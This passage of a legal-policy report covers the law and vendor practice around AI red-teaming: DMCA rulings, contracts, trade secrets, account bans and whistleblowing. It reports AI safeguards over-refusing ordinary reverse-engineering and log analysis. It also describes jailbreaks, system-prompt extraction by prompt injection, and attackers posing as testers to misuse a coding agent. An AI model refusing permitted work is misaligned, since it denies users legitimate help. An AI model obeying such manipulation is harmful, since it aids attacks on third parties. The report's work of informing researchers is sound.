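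### Why the Register refused

Register Shira Perlmutter recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed her advice. She explained her reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), where she agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She thought that if it did involve copying, all four fair use factors would favour the researchers.

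The petition failed on causation. An exemption removes only the threat of a claim under section 1201, so the supporters had to show that this threat was deterring them. Perlmutter limited her analysis to generative AI systems that run on a vendor's servers because the supporters had reported no trouble with models they could download. Vendors can suspend accounts on server-based systems whether or not section 1201 applies.

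The supporters' own examples also did not show that section 1201 had deterred research. *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. It did not say that the researchers would have got round the suspensions if the law had allowed it. Midjourney banned a researcher who had reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney added a warning about legal action to its terms, but the U.S. Copyright Office found no evidence that the company had threatened or brought a section 1201 claim over the new accounts.

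Perlmutter was probably right that an exemption would not have kept researchers' accounts open. She may have asked for too much proof of a chilling effect, since research that nobody starts leaves little evidence. She did not require proof of actual threats, but because she doubted that section 1201 applied at all, she wanted either concrete examples of abandoned research or an objective reason to fear a claim. NTIA gave more weight to the fears researchers reported. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, attributed such disagreements to the agencies' different roles. NTIA tends to consider policy, while the Copyright Office considers what the statute allows it to do.

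Perlmutter also thought an exemption could backfire by implying that any research outside its terms was illegal. She had reservations about authorizing tests on servers that researchers had no legal right to access. Generating answers costs money, and heavy unauthorized use might make it harder for vendors to offer free or cheap services.

### Which techniques the Register cleared

The decision is most useful to researchers for its account of what does not count as circumvention. Opening a new account after a ban probably does not. A login page is an access control, but someone who enters valid credentials has used it as intended, even if she obtained them in breach of the vendor's terms. Most district courts that have considered the matter agree. Breaking into the login system itself would count as circumvention.

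Perlmutter reached the same conclusion about rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make in a given time. A rate limit requires users to refrain from doing something, whereas an access control requires them to supply something, such as a password. Also, a program that waits before retrying complies with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write one.

Jailbreak prompts were the most contested technique. (In earlier copyright proceedings, "jailbreaking" had meant removing restrictions on a phone or similar device.) The U.S. Copyright Office found that filters, system prompts and safety training do not control access in the statutory sense. It reasoned that users don't need a key, because countless prompts pass through without difficulty. The evidence also indicated that the system processed a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other. Shira Perlmutter, the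 Register of Copyrights, thought that a claim over fine-tuning, in which a user trains a model further on their own data, would probably fail too, partly because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident.

NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. In its view, a researcher who uses one to extract a system prompt does circumvent an access control, because the vendor has trained the model not to reveal that text. This case for liability is stronger than most because the system prompt already exists and the vendor is withholding it. Still, Perlmutter's reading seems closer to the statute. Under the statute, an access control grants access to people who apply the right information with the owner's authority, and no such information exists for a model trained never to reveal its instructions.

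HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* described the petition's outcome as reducing legal risk without giving the full protection requested. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that researchers threatened under section 1201 for using these techniques might now have grounds to call the threat bogus. They warned that breaking encryption or digital rights management for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

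The decision gives less certainty than an exemption would have. An exemption is a regulation that a defendant can rely on in court, whereas a judge may find the Register's analysis persuasive but does not have to follow it. Her findings also depend on the evidence she had, which she called thin in places. She declined NTIA's alternative request to interpret the security-research exemption as covering some trustworthiness research, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption.

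Researchers have another opportunity in the current proceeding, which opened in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due on August 24, and on October 28 the Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and opponents' on February 22, 2027. *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, by the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin, asks the Office to renew the security-research exemption. It will probably be renewed, since the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

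### Terms of service as contracts

At the 2024 hearing Steven Englund, who represented the film, music, game and news companies, pointed out that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". American courts generally enforce online terms that a user has clicked to accept. For a contract claim, the vendor has to show only that the researcher agreed to a rule, broke it and caused a loss, even if she bypassed no digital lock and intended no harm.

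AI companies' usage rules are often broad enough to cover routine safety testing. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, users could not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's 2025 usage policy banned jailbreaking for harmful outputs "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Midjourney warned users that trying to infringe intellectual property with its service could lead to "legal action or a permanent ban from the Service".

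OpenAI and Anthropic also banned reverse engineering and using their services to develop competing models. Vendors have good reason for these rules, since a rival could otherwise cheaply train an imitation on a model's answers. But an academic who trains a small open model on a chatbot's answers, to study whether flaws carry over from one to the other, could be accused of doing the same.

Proving a breach is much easier than proving damages. A court normally tries to put the vendor in the position it would have been in had the user kept her promise. If she paid for her subscription and stayed within its limits, her prompts probably cost the vendor little or nothing beyond what the subscription covered. The vendor could try to claim for the hours its staff spent investigating her account. Its largest loss might be revenue from customers who left after reading her report, which it would have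 difficulty recovering.

X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and published critical reports. X claimed that the nonprofit had breached the site's terms of service and cost the company tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, finding that X wanted to punish the nonprofit for its speech and could not use a contract claim to recover losses from advertisers' reaction to that speech. The judge applied California's law against suits that target protected speech, which lets a successful defendant recover legal fees. X appealed. Many other states have weaker laws of this kind or none.

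A vendor can make damages easier to prove by setting a sum in its terms. In November 2024, X set damages for the mass collection of posts at $15,000 per million. Courts refuse to enforce such a sum if it is really a penalty. A vendor may also ask for an injunction ordering a researcher to stop testing or delete the results, which for many researchers would be worse than a modest award of damages.

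Even a weak contract claim can deter disclosure, because each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers. The defendant has to answer the complaint, preserve her records and perhaps hand over years of email before a judge decides whether the vendor lost anything. A large vendor can easily afford this, but a graduate student probably can't, and she might reasonably agree to withdraw a paper that she would have won the right to publish. A university can pay for lawyers, but the vendor's terms may make it liable for other costs. OpenAI's 2024 terms, for example, required organizations, though not individuals, to cover its costs from third-party claims arising from their use of the service.

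### OpenAI's "hacking" allegation against the *New York Times*

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. To show that OpenAI's models had memorized its journalism, the newspaper attached a hundred examples in which GPT-4 reproduced passages from its articles. In a February 26, 2024 motion, OpenAI alleged that the *Times* had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It claimed that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use, and had needed tens of thousands of attempts, to get these results. The *Times* replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

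OpenAI did not ask the court for any remedy for the alleged hacking. It used the allegation to argue that ordinary customers would never see such outputs, and asked the court to dismiss parts of the case on other grounds. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main infringement claims to proceed and dismissed some secondary ones. He did not penalize the *Times* for how it obtained its examples.

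Longpre and colleagues cited the episode in the 2024 DMCA proceeding as a sign of legal risk. The U.S. Copyright Office was unconvinced because OpenAI had not clearly linked its "hacking" allegation to section 1201. The objection is fair, and an accusation that a vendor makes while defending itself against a major lawsuit is weak evidence of how it would treat a researcher who reported a flaw privately. But the episode shows how easily a vendor can describe persistent prompting as hacking. A researcher without the newspaper's lawyers might find such an accusation frightening even if no legal claim came with it.

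OpenAI's objection to the number of attempts also had some merit. A flaw that appears once in ten thousand tries is less serious than one that appears every time, so researchers are more persuasive when they report both successes and failures. But their logs can also help a vendor prove that the researchers broke its terms.

### System prompts as trade secrets

A company may call its system prompt a trade secret because the prompt can contain its solution to a difficult problem, such as how to make a chatbot give cautious medical answers. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The owner must also show that someone acquired, disclosed or used it wrongfully, typically after obtaining it by "improper means". The Act defines these to include theft and misrepresentation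 but expressly excludes reverse engineering from the definition.

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had posed as a qualified medical professional to get into the service, then used prompt injection to extract the system prompt. Its claims included trade-secret misappropriation, breach of contract and violation of the CFAA.

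The most damaging allegation is the false identity, because misrepresentation is an improper means under the Act whether or not prompt injection is. Pathway was also a competitor that could have used the prompt in its own product. A researcher who signs up under her own name and sends the prompt only to the vendor is in a much better position on both points.

A researcher who did not lie could argue that asking a model questions and studying its answers is reverse engineering. The vendor would reply that its terms forbid reverse engineering. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that breaching such a ban does not by itself make reverse engineering an improper means, though the company could still sue for breach of contract. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is less helpful to researchers, because a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a large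 part of a database could be improper even though anyone could look up individual entries. An extraction that takes thousands of automated queries is closer to the copying in *Compulife* than one that takes a single question.

The vendor would also have to prove that its prompt was secret and valuable. Many system prompts are mostly routine instructions about tone and format, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. If a few ordinary questions can reveal a prompt, a court may doubt that the vendor took reasonable measures to protect it. But publishing a prompt that is a trade secret can destroy its value, and courts can double the damages for wilful and malicious misappropriation. A researcher can usually demonstrate the flaw to the vendor with a short extract and describe it publicly without publishing the rest of the prompt.

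### Images that are illegal to create or keep

The Hacking Policy Council argued for a copyright exemption using the example of testing whether someone could manipulate an AI system into producing synthetic child abuse material. This test is important, but a copyright exemption would not have made it legal. Federal law prohibits possessing child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not distinguish from images of a real child. The maximum sentence for a first offence is generally 10 years, or 20 if the images show a child under 12.

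Prosecutors must prove that the person knew what she had, so calling this strict liability is not quite accurate. She has not committed the offence if a model produces such an image without her knowledge. But her reason for having it is not a defence. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a journalist who had traded such images and claimed he was researching a story. A researcher who deliberately tests a safeguard and saves the failures as evidence would face the same difficulty.

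The one narrow defence covers a person who had fewer than three images and who promptly, in good faith, either destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without showing them to anyone else. This could protect a tester who comes across a single image and reports it immediately. It is little use for a systematic study, which might need hundreds of attempts, or for coordinated disclosure, because the tester cannot send the image to the vendor as proof. US online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material on their systems to a national clearinghouse, so even a vendor that believes the tester acted in good faith may have to report her.

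The law is less clear on plainly artificial images, such as cartoons. A separate law bans obscene images of this kind, but in February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, citing the constitutional right to possess obscene material privately. Researchers would be unwise to rely on this ruling, because the government appealed it and it did not affect the man's other charges, including one for producing the images.

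British law also treats possessing an indecent image of a child differently from making one, which includes generating it with AI. A legitimate reason can be a defence to possession but not to making. In November 2025 the UK government proposed allowing authorized AI developers and child-protection organizations to test, under safeguards, whether models can generate such images. The proposal would not cover outside researchers without authorization. In 2019, by contrast, Parliament amended the offence of collecting information useful to terrorists to recognize academic research and journalism as possible reasonable excuses.

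A researcher without authorization is safest not trying to generate such images at all. She can instead test whether an image model blocks lawful adult nudity that its vendor has banned, and report a failure as a warning about the model's safeguards in general. This leaves open the most serious question, whether the model would generate the illegal images, but she has no legally safe way to test that herself.

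### Triggers, penalties and defences

The table covers US law and assumes an outside researcher who acts in good faith and does not sell what she finds.

| Law | What triggers it | Who can bring it | Realistic worst case | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA section 1201 | Circumventing a technological control on access to a copyrighted work | Anyone injured by the violation; federal prosecutors only if it was wilful and for gain | A costly suit and statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act | Prompting, opening new accounts and working around rate limits are probably not circumvention, as the Copyright Office found in 2024 |
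| Contract | Breaking terms the user accepted, such as a ban on bypassing safeguards | The vendor | An order to stop testing or delete results, modest damages and large legal bills | The vendor suffered no provable loss, or had promised not to sue |
| Trade-secret law | Acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it afterwards | The secret's owner; federal prosecutors in serious cases | An order against publication, damages and legal bills | The information was not secret, or she obtained it by reverse engineering without deception |
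| Law on child sexual abuse material | Knowingly possessing an illegal image, whatever the purpose | Federal or state prosecutors | Years in prison | Fewer than three images, promptly destroyed or reported to law enforcement |

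## Account suspensions and legal threats against outside researchers

A vendor can close a researcher's account much more quickly than it can sue her. Closing an account requires no court, and the terms of service usually leave the decision to the vendor. Legal threats against people who report AI flaws seem to be rarer, at least in public, but even an informal threat can frighten a researcher who doesn't know how far the company will go.

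### How a vendor cuts off a tester

The process usually starts with a classifier, a program that scans prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use. Vendors have published most about the classifiers that look for hacking. The mildest response to a flagged request is to switch the user to another model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors on its coding agent Codex sent high-risk requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. Similarly, *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a classifier at Anthropic flags a request to Claude Opus 5.5 as cyber-related, the older Opus 4.8 answers it and handles the rest of the session unless the user switches back. Anthropic tells users that this is normal routing and does not count against their account.

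OpenAI may also withhold an answer after an extra check. OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of such a check does not in itself mean they have broken the rules.

If the suspicious activity continues, the tester can lose access altogether. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that once API activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access while it reviews what happened, apparently for seven days unless the customer gets the decision reversed sooner. The document mentions human review and warnings before a suspension only when an organization has given each user a separate identifier and OpenAI cuts off just one user. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization, so a university lab that shares one account could lose access because of a single student's experiment.

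Users often learn of a permanent ban through an email that names a category, such as "cyber abuse", with little detail. OpenAI's grounds for deactivating an account include circumventing security or access restrictions, which could describe much jailbreak testing. Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to violate its usage policy and may ban them for repeated violations.

Opening a new account may not help a suspended researcher. In November 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber complained that OpenAI had closed their account over an alleged link to another account it had closed earlier, but denied ever having a second account, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封*, 2026). In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Account deactivated after 6 hours*, another user reported that a second account on the same email domain was locked immediately. Around November 2, OpenAI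 also began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, according to the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心, *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号*, 2026). The limit is probably aimed at people who resell access, but it could also hinder researchers who keep several test accounts to avoid accessing strangers' data.

The last step is the appeal, which OpenAI accepts through a link in its email or a web form, and Anthropic through a form that banned users can reach by logging in. The subscriber with the alleged second account received a refusal in about an hour. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) cites complaints of rejections within minutes during a wave of deactivations that began on November 7. OpenAI had not explained the wave by the following day. In another forum thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user complained of an automated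 rejection, and OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again but could not say how long that would take.

These reports come from people with a grievance, some of whom may have broken the rules. People whose appeals succeed have less reason to post. But if OpenAI does refuse appeals within minutes, it seems very unlikely that anyone has studied the logs properly.

### What a suspended researcher loses

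Prepaid credit is the easiest loss to measure, but probably not the worst for most researchers. A suspension can also cut a researcher off from her evidence. If she found a flaw in a chatbot, her chat history may be the only record of it once the vendor changes the model. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, but may restrict what they can retrieve, depending on the violation. Several OpenAI users reported losing access to years of notes and conversations. Researchers can protect their evidence by keeping copies outside the account from the first day of testing.

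Suspensions disrupt experiments even if the vendor later restores access. A researcher comparing how often five chatbots give dangerous medical advice needs to ask all five the same questions at about the same time. If one vendor suspends her halfway through, she may return to a changed model and have to start again or drop that vendor from the study. While suspended, she also can't check whether the vendor has fixed a flaw she reported. An 11-day suspension takes up about an eighth of the usual 90-day wait before publication.

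A researcher who doesn't notice a switch from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 could attribute the older model's answers to the newer one. OpenAI's API logs show which model responded, so she can catch the mistake by checking them.

A ban can also take away tools that a researcher needs for other work, such as writing code or analysing data. Refusals can have the same effect without a ban. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with Claude, but its safeguards often flagged the attack logs as an attack. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run on their own machines, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Matt Brown, a security researcher who uses AI to examine household devices, is buying hardware to run models on his own machines too. *Codex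 and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) quotes him as complaining that the big labs' rules "will randomly change without warning".

Brown can examine a gas monitor with almost any capable model. Someone who is studying a flaw in ChatGPT has to use ChatGPT.

### Midjourney and the film stills

In December 2023 Reid Southen, a concept artist who had worked on *The Matrix Resurrections*, found that version 6 of the image generator Midjourney could produce pictures very close to frames from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then tested it more widely. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* presents their images of recognizable actors and characters from films, television and video games, along with similar experiments on OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

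Reports differ on how hard this was. Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement* said that even the simplest prompts could work, while DailyAI's *Generative AI’s plagiarism problem a legal risk to users* (2024) referred to careful prompting. If a simple prompt is enough, customers may infringe copyright without meaning to.

Midjourney closed Southen's account and deleted his image history on the day he publicized his early results. Marcus called this retaliation. The reported reason was a violation of the terms of service. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, which suggests that Midjourney suspended at least one of those too.

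Midjourney then added a clause warning of bans and legal action for users who try to infringe intellectual property. Users arguably bear some of the responsibility. DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023) asked whether an artist whose work someone had photocopied would complain to Xerox. Unlike a photocopier, which copies only what its user puts on the glass, Midjourney's model had learned the films in training. The new clause makes testing awkward, because anyone checking whether the model reproduces protected images has to try to make it do so.

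### OpenAI's "cyber abuse" bans

On November 10, 2026, the technology site 404 Media reported that AI companies were blocking people who used coding agents for reverse engineering, or taking a product's software apart to learn how it works. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) described owners who had used a popular tool of that name to revive abandoned gadgets or remove ads from their televisions. Claude was now refusing many such tasks, and OpenAI had warned, restricted or banned some Codex users.

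The best-documented ban involved a security researcher known online as log4j. On October 21 he published a teardown of his own 2025 Samsung television, which he had analysed with OpenAI's help. Two days later OpenAI deactivated his account for "cyber abuse", and he lost access to about $500 in credit. He said he had only examined his own device and had never used OpenAI's models to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days. According to 新智元, OpenAI's email apologized and admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, but did not explain the mistake.

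Other users also reported bans or warnings. One said on October 12 that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried the reverse-engineering tool with Codex. Another received a warning on November 2 after a security review of their own code. In the forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user claimed to have done only ordinary web development. OpenAI has not disclosed how many accounts it restricted. 机器之心 treated the apology to log4j as an isolated case. His public profile may have helped him, since criticism of OpenAI had become loud by then.

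These cases involved using AI to study a television, not flaws in the AI itself. The bans therefore did not punish anyone for reporting a problem with OpenAI's models, and nobody has shown that they were retaliation. They matter here because the same safeguards and appeals process would apply to someone testing the models.

The available evidence points more to badly drawn restrictions than to big AI companies protecting big hardware makers, which was Koebler's interpretation. On October 26 the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that Codex users were free to reverse engineer. Cornelißen likewise found no official ban at OpenAI or Anthropic. Brown thinks the labs set their filters too strictly because they are under pressure not to help criminals. Koebler also mentioned the closure of Decomp.wtf, a tool for decompiling games, but VPNLab.io found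 that its author closed it after other hobbyists objected.

新智元 contrasted OpenAI's apology with Anthropic's tighter restrictions and concluded that OpenAI was more open. For a researcher this is debatable, because the reported account bans all came from OpenAI, while Claude users mostly got refusals or an older model. These limits are irritating and have interrupted people working on their own 3D printers and old games, but the users kept their accounts.

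### Eurostar and the accusation of blackmail

A company can also respond to a report by accusing its author of a crime. Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, examined train operator Eurostar's customer-service chatbot under the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. Its researchers found they could get past the chatbot's guardrails, extract internal instructions and insert web code into its replies. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, part of the problem was that the system properly checked only the latest messages in a conversation.

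The firm sent its first report on June 11, 2025, and heard nothing. It followed up by email, then reached Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn on July 7, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar told the researchers it had no record of their warnings, apparently because it had outsourced its handling of reports at about the time the first one arrived. Eurostar had a disclosure policy, but it didn't help while nobody was reading the reports. Eurostar took nearly four weeks to respond, while CISA and its partners suggest two or three business days.

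Hackread reported that Eurostar accused the researchers of blackmail. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave a milder account, in which a security executive suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the problem could be seen as blackmail. Both accounts rely on what Pen Test Partners reported. The firm replied that it had disclosed the flaws in good faith.

In English law, blackmail requires an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause someone else a loss. Asking a company to answer a vulnerability report falls far short of this definition. But a manager who has never heard of coordinated disclosure might take a publication date as a threat, particularly if it comes from a firm that sells security testing. Researchers can reduce this risk by explaining the practice in their first message and never mentioning payment.

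Eurostar fixed the flaws. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, it maintained that the chatbot had never been connected to customer accounts and that no data had been at risk. Pen Test Partners agreed that the chatbot had no access to sensitive customer data, but warned that the weaknesses would be more serious if Eurostar later added bookings or accounts. Pen Test Partners published its findings on December 22, 2025, 194 days after the first report, more than twice the usual 90-day wait.

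Some specialists thought the findings were overstated. A developer of the AI-testing tool Promptfoo, who writes as mldangelo, argued that they were mostly expected chatbot behaviour or possible improvements, along with one minor web bug. On this view, a vulnerability normally requires someone to cross a security boundary and show a real impact. The criticism is reasonable and may help explain why Eurostar was in no hurry, but it does not justify talk of blackmail, since companies routinely receive minor and mistaken reports and can decline them.

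### Telling retaliation from routine enforcement

The two differ in whether the vendor would have imposed the same penalty if the researcher had kept quiet. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly, but four kinds of evidence help.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a vendor tolerates weeks of testing and closes the account hours after the researcher publishes, the publication probably had something to do with it, though it may only have drawn attention to a genuine violation. The vendor's stated reason is more convincing if the rule it cites existed at the time and fits what the researcher did. How the vendor treated similar users is usually the best evidence, but the vendor holds nearly all of that data. If people who sent the same prompts and published nothing also lost their accounts, publication is unlikely to be the cause. A vendor that reverses its decision on appeal has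 probably made a mistake, while an unexplained refusal is consistent with either retaliation or ordinary enforcement.

| Case | Timing | Stated reason | Similar users | Appeal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney and Southen | Same day he publicized results | Breach of terms, later amended to cover such tests | Others noticed similar images, but his ban drew the attention | Outcome unknown | Retaliation is plausible but unproven |
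| OpenAI and log4j | Two days after he published a teardown | "Cyber abuse" | Others reported bans or warnings for similar or more ordinary work | Account restored with an apology | Mistaken enforcement |
| Eurostar and Pen Test Partners | After repeated attempts to get a reply | Possible blackmail | Unknown | No formal penalty to appeal | A hostile reaction to the report, with no penalty |

The evidence of retaliation is strongest for Midjourney. Southen had criticized its product, which gave it a motive, and it acted within hours. It also can't have based the first ban on its new intellectual property clause, which it added afterwards. Midjourney may instead have been enforcing an older rule, or responding to a user mass-producing images that could get it sued. Its internal records would probably settle the question.

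The timing of log4j's account suspension alone would be misleading evidence of retaliation. OpenAI had no obvious reason to resent his television teardown, and according to Cornelißen, log4j believed his work had tripped an automated safeguard. Unverified complaints from other users support his explanation.

Eurostar's remark is hard to classify. It was plainly a reaction to the researchers' persistence in reporting, so its link to disclosure is clearer than in either of the other cases. But Eurostar neither sued nor closed an account, and the researchers published anyway. A student working alone might have stopped after such a remark.

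### When testers and attackers look alike

Vendors argue that they often can't tell a tester from an attacker from the logs. OpenAI points out that the same techniques serve defence and attack, including vulnerability research and the analysis of malicious software. Attackers also lie about their purpose. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (August 2026) reported that a ransomware group had posed as testers to get help from Cursor's coding agent, then used the agent against seven companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that attackers typically combine AI with other tools and platforms, so a vendor may see only part of an operation. If a vendor explains exactly what triggered a ban, the next attacker can avoid that trigger.

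This is a good argument for acting quickly on suspicion. A ransomware group can do a lot of damage while a vendor waits for a reply to an email. The argument supports withholding an answer, switching the user to a weaker model or suspending access for a few days, since these measures do fairly little harm to an honest user if the suspicion is mistaken.

If testers and attackers look alike, many of the people banned will be testers, which makes the case for permanent bans without an appeal much weaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a thousand people who use a model for security work is an attacker, and that a classifier catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 such users, it would flag 99 attackers and 999 innocent people, so about nine in ten bans would be mistakes. Vendors do not publish the real figures, but OpenAI acknowledges that its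 systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research. At a company with hundreds of millions of users, even occasional errors can affect many people.

An appeal is useful because it adds information that the logs lack. A receipt, for example, could show that log4j owned the television. A researcher might also supply a university address, an ethics approval or a vendor's acknowledgement of her earlier reports. Attackers can forge some of this evidence, so reviewers would need time to check it, and reviewing every appeal carefully would be expensive. Vendors could reasonably start with the appeals that include evidence.

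The risk of helping attackers does not justify suspending an account without explanation. A vendor can name the rule, the date and the general kind of activity without revealing what set off the classifier. Even that may sometimes be too much to disclose, for example during a police investigation, but such cases are probably rare among suspended researchers.

Vendors already use evidence from outside the logs to decide whom to trust. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith work harder, and it offers broader access to security professionals who verify their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is similar and aims to decide on applications within seven business days. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest of its three tiers. The tier for red teaming, or simulated attacks, is open only to organizations.

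Both programmes are for people who use AI to secure other software, and neither offers a technical safe harbor to those who test the AI itself. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, and the company can narrow or withdraw access. Approval may not protect an OpenAI account either. One of the subscribers who lost their accounts on November 7 belonged to OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme and logged in with a physical security key. The subscriber suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different countries had caused the ban, but OpenAI gave no reason in its public reply and directed them to the appeal form.

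## Dismissal and confidentiality duties of employees and contractors

A vendor's staff often learn of a flaw long before customers do. They may have seen the test results, the plan for a fix and the email postponing it. Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee who tells an outsider about a flaw is therefore protected only if a specific law covers that report, and usually none does.

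### What an insider can lose

Almost everyone at an AI company signs a confidentiality agreement, which typically covers all non-public information about the business and continues after they leave. An unfixed flaw is non-public information, so an employee who publishes one breaches this agreement, whereas a subscriber who does so may have breached the terms of service. The company can sue the employee for breach of contract and perhaps add a trade-secret claim.

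Many AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which employees earn gradually, commonly over four years. Someone dismissed halfway through earning a hypothetical $2 million grant would lose the remaining $1 million. Some contracts also contain a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. This can go further than a duty of confidentiality because it may cover opinions and facts that are already public.

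Some employees also depend on their job for the right to live in the country. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Staff who test models for national-security risks may need a security clearance, which requires a sponsoring employer. Federal guidelines count mishandling proprietary information against a clearance applicant, so an employer's accusation could harm a later application even if no court ever examined it.

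Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a researcher who wants to work on their safety from the inside has few other places to apply. Safety nonprofits may think better of her for speaking up, but they usually pay much less.

Invited testers have no salary or equity at stake, but they often sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for early or special access, as participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty do. They can therefore know more about a model than ordinary subscribers but be less free to discuss it. Organizations that evaluate models professionally also have reason to be cautious, because a vendor that dislikes their report can decline to invite them back.

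### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to give up shares reportedly worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

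Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. This is only a partial defence, because OpenAI would have had no need to carry out the threat if it had kept everyone quiet. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as reported in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling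 for whistle-blower protections*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces the letter, in which the employees argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress concerns about risk, and to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. Their boldest request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

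That summer, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman on July 22. In their letter, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and asked whether it followed the same practices. Two other members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, requested details of OpenAI's whistleblower protections to judge whether federal intervention might be necessary.

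OpenAI set up a hotline and published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements. These changes helped people who had left and people with a complaint to make internally or to a regulator, but they did not settle what a current employee could tell an outside safety organization.

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, covers his account alongside OpenAI's exit agreements.

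### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

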